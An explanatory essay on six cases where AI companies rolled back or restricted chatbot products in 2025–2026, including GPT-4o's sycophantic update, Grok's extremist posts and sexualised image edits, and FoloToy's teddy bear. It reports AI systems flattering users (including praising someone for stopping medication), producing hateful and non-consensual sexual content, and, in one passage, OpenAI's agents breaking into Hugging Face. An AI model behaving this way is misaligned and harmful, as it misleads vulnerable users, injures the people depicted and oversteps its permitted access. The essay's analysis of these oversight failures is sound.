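OpenAI had some warning before the release. A few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and no pre-release test measured it. The automated test results were good, and the small group of users who received the new version in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on these results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

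A bigger trial would probably not have exposed the problem. The fault was common, but the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and many people like flattery.

OpenAI began releasing the new version of ChatGPT's model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, users posted conversations in which ChatGPT praised absurd business ideas or congratulated someone for stopping their medication. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

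The whole episode therefore lasted about five days, which is fast for a product recall. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 of them had asked for advice during a mental-health crisis in those five days, 5,000 people could have received the flattering version.

OpenAI spent much of the last day keeping the service stable while it changed the model. Stopping a model can be far quicker than replacing one. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Stopping ChatGPT this way would leave hundreds of millions of people without the service, so a day's delay was probably reasonable for a fault like flattery, especially with the new instructions already in place.

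The programmer Simon Willison criticised OpenAI's short first public explanation as "relatively thin", but he compared the fuller account of 2 May to a good engineering report on an outage (Willison, 2025). In the fuller account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the measurements look good. It also promised to announce small updates, because it had not announced this one.

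The rollback removed the worst version of GPT-4o but did not eliminate the model's sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing this risk for some time before the update. In July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) was still examining harms linked to ChatGPT's flattery, after a newspaper investigation into people whose conversations with the chatbot had sent them "spiraling".

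Some users had also become attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, they protested so strongly that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, several families had sued over deaths they linked to the chatbot.

### Grok in July 2025

xAI had trouble with Grok's hidden instructions well before July. In February 2025 the chatbot briefly refused to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI blamed an employee who had changed the instructions without approval. In May another unauthorised change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI promised closer review and a monitoring team on duty day and night.

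On the night of 7 July, xAI updated the software behind Grok's account on the social network X. According to the company, this reactivated old instructions telling the chatbot not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it answered. The next day Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". After about 16 hours xAI stopped the account from posting text replies. It deleted many of the posts, removed the instructions and apologised on 12 July.

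This shutdown was partial, since people could still use Grok elsewhere, and it did not delay the next product. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, without a safety report according to Fortune (2025). Samuel Marks, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called this "reckless" and pointed out that the new model searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI changed the instructions again to stop these searches.

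Hidden instructions are the easiest part of a chatbot to repair because changing them doesn't require retraining the model. They are also easy to change without proper review, so a company that can correct them in minutes may respond quickly to each incident and still have another incident two months later.

### Grok's sexualised images in January 2026

In late December 2025 X made it easy to edit any posted photograph with Grok. Users soon asked Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that the chatbot had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

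xAI first responded by restricting access. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, though free users could still make images in Grok's separate app. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia a day later. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. Two days after that, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that it would block such images in countries where they were illegal.

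The company had updated its safety framework on 30 December, while people were already complaining. The updated framework discusses two major categories of AI risk (xAI, 2025). An earlier draft, quoted by METR, lists them as malicious use and loss of control, but its proposed tests for malicious use concerned weapons and large-scale violence. It offered little protection to people whose clothes Grok had removed in photographs.

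Requiring payment reduced the number of people who could abuse the tool and made them easier to identify, but it also meant charging for a harmful feature. The later limit on outputs targeted the harm much more directly, but it still depended on software recognising every forbidden request. When Reuters journalists tested Grok in late January, it often produced sexualised pictures of people even after the journalists had told it that the subjects had not consented.

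Removing photo editing would have worked more reliably, but it would also have blocked harmless uses such as changing a background. Switching off Grok entirely would have gone further than the problem required, because its text answers did not cause this harm.

National blocks cut off the whole chatbot, even for students who only wanted help with homework. People could also get around them with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. A block in Malaysia restricts only users there, so somebody in Canada could still upload a Malaysian woman's photograph, whereas a limit on xAI's servers protects her wherever the user is.

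The blocks may have been more useful as a way to put pressure on X. The company tightened its limits within four days of Indonesia's decision, although several governments were demanding action at the same time. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, both after X gave assurances.

Regulators continued their work after that, and French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) describes the search as a shift from voluntary dialogue to criminal enforcement and contrasts it with Washington, which largely stood aside.

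### FoloToy's teddy bear

FoloToy, a small Singapore company, sold an AI teddy bear called Kumma that ran on GPT-4o. On 13 November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests in which the bear told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual fetishes in detail. The safeguards tended to weaken as conversations went on, so a short test could have missed the worst answers.

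FoloToy suspended sales within about a day and announced a safety audit. OpenAI cut off the developer for breaking its rules. Suspending sales protected only families who had not yet bought the bear, as a withdrawal does under EU law. Cutting off the model could also affect bears already sold, provided that FoloToy did not connect them to another model.

OpenAI could act quickly because it hosted the model. It had an interest in knowing that a customer was selling its model to children, but it acted only after the consumer group published its findings.

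FoloToy put the bear back on sale before the end of November, after what it described as a week of testing and improvements. The bear's settings again offered OpenAI models. Neither company published test results that would let parents judge whether the repair worked in long conversations.

### Other products that companies restricted

At the end of October 2025, Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. It acted within about two days of a complaint from Senator Marsha Blackburn that Gemma had invented a rape allegation against her. Google argued that it had never meant the model to answer factual questions from the public. On that view, the removal dealt with the misuse that most worried Google. But Gemma is an open-weight model, so developers could still download it, and it could still produce the same falsehood elsewhere.

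Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, moved far more slowly. A 14-year-old user died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother sued that October. The company added safety features but did not end open-ended chats for under-18s until November 2025, after further lawsuits and growing pressure from regulators. Adults could keep using the service as before.

In January 2026 Google removed some of the AI summaries shown above its search results for questions about liver tests, after The Guardian reported that they gave misleading figures that did not account for a patient's age or sex. The newspaper found that slightly rewording a question could still bring up a summary, a common weakness of removing outputs one query at a time.

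Some of the more drastic stops of 2026 affected models that the public could not use. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training, and put its largest training run on hold, according to The Next Web. Such decisions, like Anthropic's suspension of live internet access in its own tests, use up time and computing power but don't take a product away from customers. In June, by contrast, Anthropic shut down two released models following a government order.

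### What prompted companies to act

| Case | Main pressure | Time to first action | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | User complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring | About 2 days after full release | Whole update reversed |
| Grok, July 2025 | Offensive public posts | About 16 hours after the change | Text replies on X stopped |
| FoloToy, November 2025 | A consumer group's tests | About a day after publication | All sales stopped, briefly |
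| Gemma, October 2025 | A senator's complaint | About 2 days | Removed from one website |
| Grok, January 2026 | Public images, then regulators | About 2 weeks after the images spread | Image feature restricted |
| Character.AI, November 2025 | Deaths, lawsuits and regulators | 13 months after the first death lawsuit | Open-ended chat ended for minors |

The response times are only roughly comparable, because some are counted from the faulty release and others from when outsiders published their evidence. FoloToy's bear had been on sale for some time before anyone tested it, so the company's one-day response doesn't show how well it monitored its product.

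Publicity played a part in every case. Companies responded most slowly to the most serious harm, perhaps because it was also the hardest to see. Millions of people could see the insults and pictures Grok posted, but a teenager's conversation with an invented character stayed on the teenager's phone until a family or a court obtained it. Outside testers can expose problems in private conversations before anyone is hurt, as they did with the teddy bear.

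Records of harm had less influence than their importance would suggest. A single embarrassing screenshot can be convincing because anyone can understand it, but proving that a chatbot contributed to a death takes medical records, long transcripts and expert argument. Companies can reasonably dispute the cause, but they can also restrict the riskiest use in the meantime, as Character.AI eventually did.

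### Do commercial incentives slow companies down?

A company that removes a popular product loses money and may lose customers to a rival. Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The GPT-4o case shows that measures of customer satisfaction can also favour harmful behaviour, which is a less obvious form of the problem. The update could go out without anyone at OpenAI choosing profit over safety, as long as they trusted a trial in which users liked being flattered.

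However, a scandal damages a company's reputation, and updates to hosted software are easy to reverse. OpenAI still had the previous version of GPT-4o, so it lost little more than one update's improvements by going back. Few parents will buy a toy bear that talks about knives, so FoloToy had strong reason to act fast.

Both arguments can be right, because the cost of acting varies widely between cases. Suppose bad publicity costs a company $300,000 a day. If reversing an update would lose it $50,000 a day, the company will reverse it at once. If the harm comes from a feature that earns $1 million a day, the same publicity will not be enough to make the company remove it, but the company has a reason to look for a cheaper restriction. This fits the record fairly well. Companies reversed faulty updates within days, but they restricted image editing and teenage chats, which attracted users,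 in stages or after long delays.

If that explanation is right, voluntary action will be least reliable when a harmful product is profitable, has no earlier version to return to and causes harm in private. Lawsuits and fines matter most in those cases because they raise the cost of keeping it on the market. But customers can also pressure companies to keep a product available, as they did when they persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o.

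Six well-known cases are a biased sample, and they could make companies look either slower or faster to act than they are. Outsiders may never hear of a bad update that the developer notices and quietly reverses overnight, so the sample may miss some of the fastest responses. It also leaves out chatbots that harm people in private and stay in service because nobody connects the incidents. The six cases come mainly from consumer products with many English-speaking users, where screenshots spread easily. A bank that found a fault in its supplier's model would probably settle the matter by contract.

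Developers could reduce the bias by publishing a list of the updates they reverse, with dates and reasons. OpenAI has promised to announce even subtle updates, which would help somewhat because outsiders cannot notice the withdrawal of a version they never knew existed.
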